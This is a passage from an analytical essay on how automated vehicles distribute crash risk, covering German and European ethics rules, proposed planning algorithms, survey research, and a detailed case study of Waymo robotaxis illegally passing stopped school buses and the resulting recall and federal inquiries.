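This last sentence protects bystanders most directly. A passenger helps to create the risk by using the car, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement does not, so the software may not run over the pedestrian even to save several passengers. But the rule does not protect every third party. The driver of the small car in Goodall's freeway example has nothing to do with the driverless car next to her, but she is driving too, so rule 9 does not obviously stop the driverless car from edging towards her. It is also unclear whether the rule protects cyclists, since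 they pose some danger to pedestrians but very little to anyone in a car.

The Commission defends the exception for reducing injuries by distinguishing it from a case decided by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 2006 the court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been treating innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. Those passengers would have been identifiable, whereas when an engineer programs a car to minimize casualties, nobody yet knows who they will be. The Commission thinks such programming could be lawful if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It would then have been in the interest even of those who later die, just as compulsory vaccination is in the interest even of the few people it harms.

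This is close to Frick's argument about the risky vaccine, but the condition is stricter than his because it requires the risk to go down even for people who never ride. The exception would not cover crash programming that raised their risk by 1 in a million, however many riders it saved.

The Commission also refuses to infer from the exception that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. It classes every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, although the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect. The same rule applies when an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone. The members also considered people who are already in danger, such as four pedestrians crossing in front of a car whose brakes have failed, when the car can miss either three of them or only one. They thought it would seem reasonable to require the course that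 kills the fewest people, but they did not reach a consensus and asked for further study.

The Commission was firmer that nobody has to die for others. In one of its examples, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can avoid them only by driving over the cliff. The Commission holds that no one may require the person in the car to sacrifice themselves, but also that this person may not sacrifice uninvolved people, which the children arguably are. Both statements can be true if a car that brakes in its lane and still hits the children has failed to save them but has not sacrificed them, though that distinction may not convince their parents.

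### What Germany made law

The Commission's rules were not binding, but the government adopted an action plan to implement them in August 2017, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017). In 2021, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved. Section 1e of the Act, in force since July 2021, sets the technical requirements. Its wording on crashes originated in the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

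Every such vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets these conditions:

- Its designers must have built it to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

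The list does not include the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people. Suppose a car swerves onto the pavement to avoid an oncoming truck, killing one pedestrian to save three passengers. A manufacturer could plausibly argue that the software met all three conditions, because it reduced the number of deaths, weighed only lives against lives, and ignored everyone's age and sex. The ordinary law on homicide still applies, and the Commission pointed out that a human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably. But an engineer who read only the crash provisions of section 1e would not learn that the swerve is forbidden.

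The section protects bystanders more clearly when a vehicle is stuck. Each vehicle has a human supervisor, usually at a distance, who can then specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre, and if it would endanger other road users or uninvolved people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself into a safe state. There is no exception for manoeuvres that would help the passengers. The Bundesregierung's bill also required the vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and to hand them over when the authorities need them. An authority could use such data to find out whether a fleet tends to swerve towards pedestrians. The approval procedure is in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which a law of May 2026 amended.

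### No group worse off

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission closed the gap that rules 2 and 3 had left. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, accept that total harm must not rise, and their first recommendation adds that no category of road user may end up at greater risk than under conventional driving. In the same symbols,

$$h_g \leq h_g^0 \quad \text{for every category } g$$

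where the categories include pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers. Goodall's car fails at once, because $h_g$ goes up for pedestrians. Manufacturers may not offset extra injuries with cleaner air or less congestion, and they have to meet the standard for each new model and each software update. A company therefore cannot use the good record of its older cars to excuse a bad update.

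The fifth recommendation goes beyond preventing new transfers of harm. Bonnefon and colleagues want researchers to compare each category's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists suffer far more than their share, regulators may require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, even if this leaves less room for another category. However, harm to that other category must not rise above its current baseline.

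Suppose that human drivers cause 10 units of harm to car occupants and 20 to cyclists, and that the first version of an automated car cuts these to 6 and 18. A second version keeps further away from cyclists, and the figures become 8 and 14. Total harm falls from 24 to 22, but the update moves 2 units of risk onto car occupants. The recommendations allow this because occupants still suffer less than the 10 units of harm that human drivers cause them. They would not allow a third version that caused 11 units of harm to occupants and 5 to cyclists, although its total would be only 16.

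Whether a design is permissible therefore depends on the baseline. The group uses conventional driving as its baseline, so manufacturers may shift risk freely between road users as long as everyone's risk stays below the old level. Once most cars are automated, it will be less clear what the "current baseline" is. If regulators reset it to the first version's 6 units for occupants, the second version becomes impermissible.

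The choice of categories matters just as much. Truck drivers and small-car drivers are both vehicle occupants, so an analyst who uses only the group's four example categories would miss the shift in risk between them in the freeway lane example. The analyst would also miss the harm to the 100 pedestrians whom the imagined software fails to recognise, if safety gains for other pedestrians more than offset it. Koopman and Widen would look for finer groups, such as road workers, people with impaired mobility and people with darker skin. A regulator could apply the inequality to these groups too, but would need much more data, because serious crashes are rare and the numbers in each group would be small.

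Britain has set two overall standards and left the distribution of risk to later rules. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The first standard is more demanding than the German comparison with average human drivers, some of whom are drunk or exhausted. But neither British standard mentions particular groups, so a car that saved many occupants and killed a few more pedestrians might meet both, depending on how regulators measure a "level of safety".

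In 2022 the Law Commission recommended that regulators avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups, as Koopman and Widen note. The government could still adopt this recommendation in the statement of principles. It opened a call for evidence on the statement in June 2025. At that time, it planned pilots of driverless taxi services from spring 2026 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

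### A limit on steering

Koopman and Widen propose a simple software rule against sacrificing bystanders. The car always tries to avoid harming anyone. Once it judges that it is reasonably likely to harm someone, it may not choose a path that would harm anyone who was not already going to be harmed.

Let $D$ be the set of people whom the car will probably harm if it keeps to its present plan, and let $H(u)$ be the set it will probably harm if it takes path $u$. When $D$ is not empty, the car may take path $u$ only if

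$$H(u) \subseteq D$$

so that everyone harmed on the new path was already in danger on the old one. In their example, a car is about to hit a tree and could avoid it by running over a pedestrian. If three people are in the car, the options look like this:

| Path | People probably harmed | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the tree | The three passengers | Yes |
| Swerve onto an empty verge | Nobody | Yes |
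| Swerve onto the pavement | One pedestrian | No |

The car may do anything to make the crash with the tree less severe, but it may not hit the pedestrian to save its passengers, even if the tree would kill all three passengers. Koopman and Widen concede that this rule is probably not optimal in a utilitarian sense, but they say nobody agrees on what "optimal" means here. They offer it as a defensible rule for the time being that is consistent with the German guidelines and fairly easy to program.

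In the case of the four pedestrians and the failed brakes, all four are already in $D$, so the rule also permits the car to spare three and hit one. The rule does not require this, because its condition does not depend on the number of victims, but an engineer could program the car to choose the permitted path with the fewest victims.

The rule is less attractive when the passengers could bear the danger themselves. Brian Berkey describes such a case in *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. A bus on a cliffside road has swerved into the lane of an oncoming automated car. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of sending the bus over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the rock wall on its own side, its single passenger has a 10% chance of dying and, if he survives,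 a 50% chance of serious injury. Staying in lane means about 28 expected deaths. Hitting the wall means about 0.1 from the impact and perhaps 0.3 more from the small remaining danger to the bus.

Read literally, Koopman and Widen's rule forbids the car to hit the wall. The passenger is not in $D$, because he would be unharmed if the car kept going, and hitting the wall would give him a 55% chance of death or serious injury, which surely counts as probable harm. An engineer could avoid this result by applying the rule only to people outside the car. The car could then endanger its own passenger to save others, but could never do the reverse. That would fit Berkey's view, but the German Commission might consider it an imposed sacrifice, at least where the passenger's death was certain.

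The rule also needs a numerical threshold for "reasonably likely", and the choice of threshold can reverse the result. If the threshold is 10%, the rule permits a swerve that gives a pedestrian a 9% chance of death but forbids one that gives her an 11% chance. It gives her no protection against risks below the threshold.

### A planner that spreads risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp avoid the threshold for harm by counting every risk. Their *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes software that generates many possible paths several times a second and gives each one a penalty score. For each person $i$ on path $u$, the planner estimates the probability of a collision $p_i(u)$ and the severity of the harm $H_i(u)$. Here $H_i(u)$ is a number that depends on the path, not on the set of people harmed. The risk is $R_i(u)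 = p_i(u)\,H_i(u)$.

Several ethical principles then contribute to the cost. In simplified notation, with $n$ people, the main terms are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \text{mean of } |R_i - R_j| \qquad J_M = \max_i H_i$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, which a utilitarian would minimise. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two people, so it makes unequal paths expensive. $J_M$ gives priority to whoever could suffer the worst harm, even if that harm is unlikely. A fourth term, $J_R$, takes account of who is responsible for the danger, so that someone who drives recklessly cannot claim the same protection as someone who does not. The planner adds them up with weights,

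$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M + w_R J_R$$

and looks for a path with a low total. It also applies a cap, $R_i(u) \leq R_{\max}$ for every person. A path that puts anyone above this maximum acceptable risk is unacceptable however much it benefits the others.

Suppose the car wants to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. With invented risks, its options might be these:

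| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Truck driver | $J_B$ | $J_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Pass wide | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A planner that looked only at average risk would pass close to the cyclist rather than wide. If the equality term has the same weight, the penalties become 8.3 for the close pass and 5.3 for the wide one, so the planner would pass wide. A cap of 6 would rule out the close pass whatever the weights. Waiting is the safest and fairest option, and its only disadvantage is the delay, so the planner's behaviour also depends on how much weight its designers give to delay.

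Switching from the close pass to the wide one raises the truck driver's risk from zero to 3 units so that the cyclist can be safer. In the terms of the non-harm principle, the planner has transferred risk onto a third party for the sake of equality. Koopman and Widen's rule would not have prevented this, because no harm was yet likely on either path.

The equality term could favour making someone less safe without helping anybody. If everyone's risk in the close pass rose to 8, $J_E$ would drop from 5.3 to zero. The other terms count against this, but whether they outweigh the equality term depends on the weights. Berkey avoids the problem by putting the reduction of total deaths and injuries first, and using equality to decide only when it does not conflict with that aim.

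The cap comes closest to a right against being put at risk. But it limits the risk from each manoeuvre separately, not the total risk a person faces over a year. If the cap were a 1 in a million risk of death, and automated cars passed a pedestrian 50 times a day at that limit, her yearly risk would be about 1.8%. No real fleet would come near the limit every time, but that depends on the designers' good sense, because nothing in the formula prevents it. Hansson would also want to know whether the pedestrian ever benefits from the cars, which the cap does not take into account.

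Geisslinger and colleagues demonstrated the planner in selected situations and analysed the effects of the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They published the code, so others can change the weights and rerun the scenarios. They showed that a general-purpose planner can account for how risk is distributed in ordinary traffic as well as in rare dilemmas. Simulation is weaker evidence about safety on real roads, where a car may misjudge a cyclist's distance or next move. It also cannot determine what the weights should be.

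### What buyers want and what manufacturers owe

A manufacturer may have commercial reasons to choose weights that favour its customers. Jean-François Bonnefon, who later chaired the European expert group, investigated this with Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They ran six online surveys with about 1,900 people in the United States. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Far fewer approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian.

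The participants were much less willing to buy such a car. They tended to want other people to have self-sacrificing cars, but preferred one for themselves that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring automated cars to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 21 under such a law and 59 if the government did not regulate crash behaviour. The researchers warned that the law might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

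The surveys asked about an imaginary purchase of a product that nobody had used, and nobody had to pay. People who hail a driverless taxi do not choose its crash settings, and most probably never ask about them. The surveys are better evidence of a conflict between people's moral views and their wishes as customers than of what they would buy.

Later studies found that people's answers depend heavily on the options they get. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website made nearly 40 million choices about whom a car should spare. They tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, with large differences between countries. The preference for the young conflicts with rule 9. But the experiment forced visitors to pick a victim. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when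 people could also choose to have the car treat both sides equally, most did so for characteristics such as age and sex.

Björn Meder and colleagues (2019) asked participants about crashes with uncertain outcomes instead of certain deaths. Many regarded braking in lane as a reasonable default, even when swerving would have caused less harm on average. This gives Koopman and Widen's rule some popular support, though a common intuition could still be mistaken. Thoma's lane-change example shows how many deaths the same preference could cause across a fleet.

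Berkey takes the 2016 surveys as a warning about what companies will be tempted to do. He argues that while automated and conventional cars share the road, automated cars will at first be expensive, so their occupants will on average be richer than the people around them. If manufacturers program the cars to put their occupants first, the cars will shift danger onto people who could not afford one. He thinks firms should instead minimize total deaths and injuries and, within that limit, spread the remaining risk equally unless there is a compelling moral reason not to.

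He finds such a reason in the case of pedestrians and cyclists. He argues that a pedestrian endangers nobody by walking, whereas people who ride in cars bring a serious danger onto the street for their own benefit and so should bear more of that danger. It may therefore be impermissible to swerve into one pedestrian even to protect several occupants. He does not defend this in detail, and it fits awkwardly with the priority he gives to reducing total harm, since swerving might kill fewer people than staying on course.

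One objection is that manufacturers already do what Berkey condemns. The extra weight of a large sport utility vehicle protects its occupants but makes it more dangerous to people in smaller cars, and few people think it is wrong to sell one. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that people overlook it because most safety features harm nobody else. A seat belt, for example, protects its wearer without endangering anyone else.

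Another objection is that even selfish automated cars might make everyone safer than human drivers do. If customers refused to buy any other kind, insisting on fairness would leave everyone with today's more dangerous roads. Berkey agrees that we should then prefer the selfish cars. But he doubts that we face this choice, because companies could explain to customers that a car programmed to be fair is still much safer for them than the one they drive now. The median of 21 in the surveys suggests that customers could be hard to persuade, but the participants had heard little explanation.

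Berkey concludes that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm has done so, it is probably permissible for others to follow, because customers would switch to those cars anyway and a firm that refused to sell them would protect nobody. The duty is fragile because a pedestrian's protection would depend on the least scrupulous manufacturer, and every firm would have an incentive to claim that a competitor had sold such cars first. Berkey would prefer a law that binds every firm.

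### Dilemmas and everyday driving

Many people who work on automated driving think the attention to crash dilemmas is misplaced. Koopman and Widen expect deliberate transfers of harm to make up only a small fraction of crashes, and add that if the fraction is larger, the software probably has more serious problems. They give the American rate as about one death per 74 million miles. Even if one fatal crash in a hundred involved a genuine choice between victims, such a choice would arise only once every 7.4 billion miles.

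A driverless car constantly adjusts its speed, its position in the lane and its distance from the vehicle in front. At 100 km/h, a one-second gap behind a motorcyclist is 28 metres and a two-second gap is 56. If the motorcyclist falls, the longer gap may well save his life, and it delays the car's passengers by only about a second.

These choices also determine whether a dilemma arises at all. Suppose a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 40 km/h, the car stops after about 14.4 metres, before reaching her. At 50 km/h, it is still doing about 32 km/h when it reaches her, unless it swerves towards somebody else. Choosing the speed is therefore a more important decision than choosing where the faster car should swerve.

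Bonnefon and colleagues include this point in their sixth recommendation, which treats dilemmas as a limiting case of ordinary risk management. They consider a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car respected the group's ethical and legal principles, including those on distributing risk, throughout the sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They do not prescribe an outcome for each possible crash. On this view, the behaviour of the car that was doing 50 km/h past a school is not acceptable by default, whichever way it swerves.

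The objection is right about where most of the harm comes from, but everyday choices raise the same question about who bears the risk. Berkey similarly replies to critics of trolley cases that one can begin with outcomes that are certain and then add probabilities. Leaving a longer gap behind the motorcyclist is easy to justify because it only delays the passengers. Moving away from the truck and towards the small car is harder to justify because it makes one person safer by putting another at greater risk. Koopman and Widen's steering rule does not apply to that move, because no harm is yet likely. The European rule about categories does apply, but only if someone counts injuries separately for each group of people outside the car.

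## Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts injuries separately for several groups of people outside its cars. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million miles driven in five American areas up to the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same places, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. They also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 84% fewer with cyclists and 84% fewer with motorcyclists, counting every crash regardless of fault. If these figures are right, the service is almost the opposite of Goodall's imagined vehicle, which saves its occupants but kills more pedestrians.

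During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every state forbids this, as CBS News noted in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody has reported an injury from these incidents, but they raise the possibility that cars that are much safer for pedestrians in general are more dangerous for a small group of them, children getting on or off school buses.

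### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the miles its taxis drove. It starts with police reports and traffic data for the counties where it operates, and counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure to account for the 32% that federal researchers estimate are never reported to police.

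An edition of the data that runs to December 2025 and covers 170.7 million miles gives the actual numbers of crashes:

| Injury crashes with | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 66 | 5 | 92% | 82–98% |
| Cyclists | 46 | 7 | 85% | 69–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 31 | 6 | 81% | 58–93% |

The ranges in the last column assume that Waymo's crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual statistical model for rare events, and that the human figure is exact. Even the least favourable end of each range is a large improvement. The correction for unreported crashes does not explain the improvement either. Without it, the human figure for pedestrians would be about 45, and Waymo's five crashes would still be 89% fewer.

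Koopman and Widen raise a different problem with comparisons like this, which they call risk subsidy. Suppose automated vehicles have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary ones, but the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might then be more dangerous than a human driving the same vehicle with the same brakes. Comparing only the death rates would hide this, because the better equipment would make up for the worse driving. They cite Goodall's analysis of one driver-assistance feature, in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

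Waymo's benchmark is open to this objection because it includes old cars and drunk or exhausted drivers, whereas Waymo runs a fleet of recent Jaguars. But these differences could hardly account for a gain this large. If modern equipment alone halved the number of crashes that injure pedestrians, human drivers would have had about 33, and Waymo's five would still be 85% fewer.

Outside experts mostly accept the overall result. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation institute, in a comment that Waymo published, says that the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo concedes that no comparison is perfect. For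 instance, it cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

There is much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 220 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's 94% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how far deaths alone have fallen.

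The published tables have no row for children or for school buses. Waymo also pools all its software versions, because smaller samples would give weaker statistics. A danger to a small group could easily go unnoticed in such a total. Suppose that over the 170.7 million miles human drivers would have injured 0.2 children at school buses on average, and that Waymo's cars had injured one. The risk to these children would be five times as high, but the number of pedestrian crashes would rise only from five to six, and the reduction would fall from 92% to 91%.

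### Cars that drove past stopped buses

The incident that first drew federal attention took place in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove off along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

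According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools had counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since May. The Austin district in Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, had counted 19 by 20 November, about three months into its school year. The district's lawyer wrote that in one case the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin videos.

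Waymo explained the cause in a recall report filed on 10 December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, where a car that blocks a bus delays everyone on board. To apply the rule, the software must predict what the bus will do next. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how it made these predictions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

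Waymo's engineers had written one rule for the convenience of buses and another for the safety of the people getting on and off them. After the August release, the software sometimes put the first rule ahead of the second, though nobody at Waymo had decided to trade the children's safety for anything. The remedy was to stop the software from doing this.

Because Waymo's cars all use the same computer driver, the fault affected 3,067 vehicles at once. Koopman and Widen had warned of such a failure, saying that one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. This fault caused no crashes. Waymo adds that the sensors that detect pedestrians were working normally as the cars went past, so a car might still have braked for a child.

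The August fault does not explain every known incident. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and said the behaviour had not appeared before the August release. But Austin had recorded 19 incidents by 20 November, and Atlanta's count goes back to May.

### Austin's request and Waymo's refusal

Waymo installed its software fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin school district's lawyer complained that Waymo's cars had committed five more violations since its 5 November letter about the updates (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka,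 head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to.

Waymo refused the request from Austin's schools. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Austin's school police chief told CNN the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times.

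Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, as KSAT reported in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). He did not give a rate for either the cars or human drivers. According to the recall report, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on a recall on 2 December, so the company has some relevant data. Waymo owned all the recalled vehicles and had already updated them, so no one had to bring them in.

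Waymo responded differently to a later fault. In 2026 it found problems with how its cars behaved around construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes, according to a recall report (NHTSA, 2026). It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, nine days after it had started updating the software. The company was therefore able to withdraw part of its service while it worked on a fault. Driving badly through a freeway construction zone endangers Waymo's own passengers as well as outsiders, whereas driving past a school bus mostly endangers children on foot. This difference does not necessarily explain the two decisions, since the freeway fault may have been more dangerous.

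### What happened after the fix

The violations continued after the recall. In early December Waymo brought two cars to an Austin parking lot for four hours of tests with seven school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations that the district recorded after the tests, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total for the school year to 24. On 19 December a car appears to have slowed but not stopped completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

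The incident on 12 January had a different cause from the August fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another car had passed, the assistant wrongly answered no. The Waymo car then drove on, and one more car followed it.

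In that incident, the Waymo car initially stopped, so it was more law-abiding than the five other vehicles that passed the bus. It then passed the bus too, after the remote assistant gave it the wrong answer, so correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented the incident.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a website's account of the agency's filing. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Most of the incidents could have happened after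 the fix even if each car had become less likely to pass a bus, because the August fault lasted only about two months, the period since the fix has been much longer, and Waymo's weekly mileage has roughly doubled.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement because schools were closed for part of that time and a car can pass a bus without being cited. That happened in September 2025, in the first incident that Waymo traced to the August fault.

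### The Santa Monica collision

A Waymo car did injure a child in a separate incident on 23 January 2026, when it hit a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off time. Land Line reported in *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the one in front. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation.

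Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The company's model predicts a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction saved her from a much harder impact. But the comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed earlier. NHTSA is examining how the cars are supposed to behave near schools at such times.

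The collision does not seem to have involved a school bus, and nobody has shown that the car broke a traffic law. It is therefore not evidence about how dangerous the school bus violations were.

### Koopman and Widen's case against relying on net risk

In 2024, Koopman and Widen described a similar hypothetical case, in which automated vehicles cut total road deaths by 50% but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. Such vehicles would easily meet the German requirement of a positive risk balance, but Koopman and Widen doubt that the public would accept them. They concede that the example is probably too specific to happen, but use it to argue that it also matters who the victims are and whether the vehicles were breaking traffic rules.

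The example is persuasive partly because it would require an enormous increase in deaths at school buses. Very few of today's road deaths are of children at buses, so if total deaths halved and all the remaining victims were such children, they would be in far more danger than they are now. If the vehicles instead prevented every other kind of road death and left deaths at school buses unchanged, every remaining victim would still be a child at a bus, but the vehicles would not have shifted any risk onto these children. Showing that risk was shifted onto a group therefore requires an estimate of how many of its members would have been hurt otherwise, as well as a record of who was hurt.

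Koopman and Widen also make an argument that does not depend on such an estimate. They expect at least some people to object to crashes that follow a pattern a company could prevent at reasonable cost, even when the total number of crashes is falling. A parent in Austin could make this complaint without knowing how often human drivers pass buses. Waymo knew about the problem and could have reduced it by keeping its cars off the road for eight hours on school days. As Koopman and Widen state it, though, the argument is mainly a prediction about what the public will tolerate. Whether people are right to object depends on how much worse off the pause would have left others.

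American regulation already works partly in the way Koopman and Widen recommend. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they point out that NHTSA looks for specific dangerous behaviours and has not historically considered a vehicle's net risk. Waymo's low overall injury rate therefore did not exempt it from a recall over school buses. Koopman and Widen also acknowledge that every kind of mistake they criticise in automated vehicles is one that human drivers make too.

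### The cost of taking the cars off the road

The usual reply is that delaying a safer service also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, who argued for introducing automated vehicles once they are even 10% safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Waymo estimates that its cars now prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days and 13 injury crashes every week. At those rates, suspending the whole service for a month would mean about four more serious-injury crashes and 56 more injury crashes, assuming its passengers travelled the same distance in cars driven by humans.

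Austin asked for much less than that. In Waymo's data to December 2025, its cars had 0.65 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, compared with 3.34 for human drivers. If the city accounted for a tenth of the fleet's 2 million miles a week in late 2025, and a quarter of those miles fell within the hours the district had named, the pause would have shifted 50,000 miles a week to human drivers and caused about one extra injury crash every seven weeks. The district was recording a little over one violation a week, so the pause would have reduced total injuries only if more than about one in ten of the violations it prevented would have hurt someone. That rate seems too high, since none of the 24 violations led to a collision, and some of the human drivers who replaced the taxis would have passed buses too.

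On these assumptions Waymo was probably right about net risk. But the calculation offsets injuries to children at bus stops against injuries to other people in traffic, which is what Koopman and Widen object to. It also compares the full pause only with doing nothing. Waymo could have kept its cars away from streets with scheduled bus stops at those hours, or put safety drivers in them, and either would have kept more of the benefits than a full pause.

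The result would also be different for severe injuries. With the same assumptions and Waymo's Austin figures, the pause would have caused about one extra serious-injury crash every two years. It would have prevented as many serious injuries as it caused if one violation in 150 seriously injured a child. Twenty-four violations without a collision are far too few to rule out that rate.

### Whether the cars shifted risk onto children

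Whether Waymo's service transferred risk onto these children depends on what the service is compared with. The August release very probably made them less safe than Waymo's earlier software did, since the company says the release introduced the fault. It is still unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers, because nobody has published a rate for either.

Let $n$ be the number of times a fleet meets a stopped school bus, $q$ the proportion of those meetings in which a car illegally passes, and $c$ the chance that such a pass injures a child. The expected number of injured children is

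$$n \times q \times c$$

and Waymo has made these children less safe if the product is higher for its cars than for the human drivers they replaced. Waymo might do better on one factor and worse on another. If its cars passed buses twice as often as human drivers did, but were only a fifth as likely to hit a child when they did so, the children's risk would fall by 60%.

Waymo's only figure for $n$ is "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, from a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Nobody outside the company can calculate $q$ from that. NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The answer would supply $n$ for Waymo's cars.

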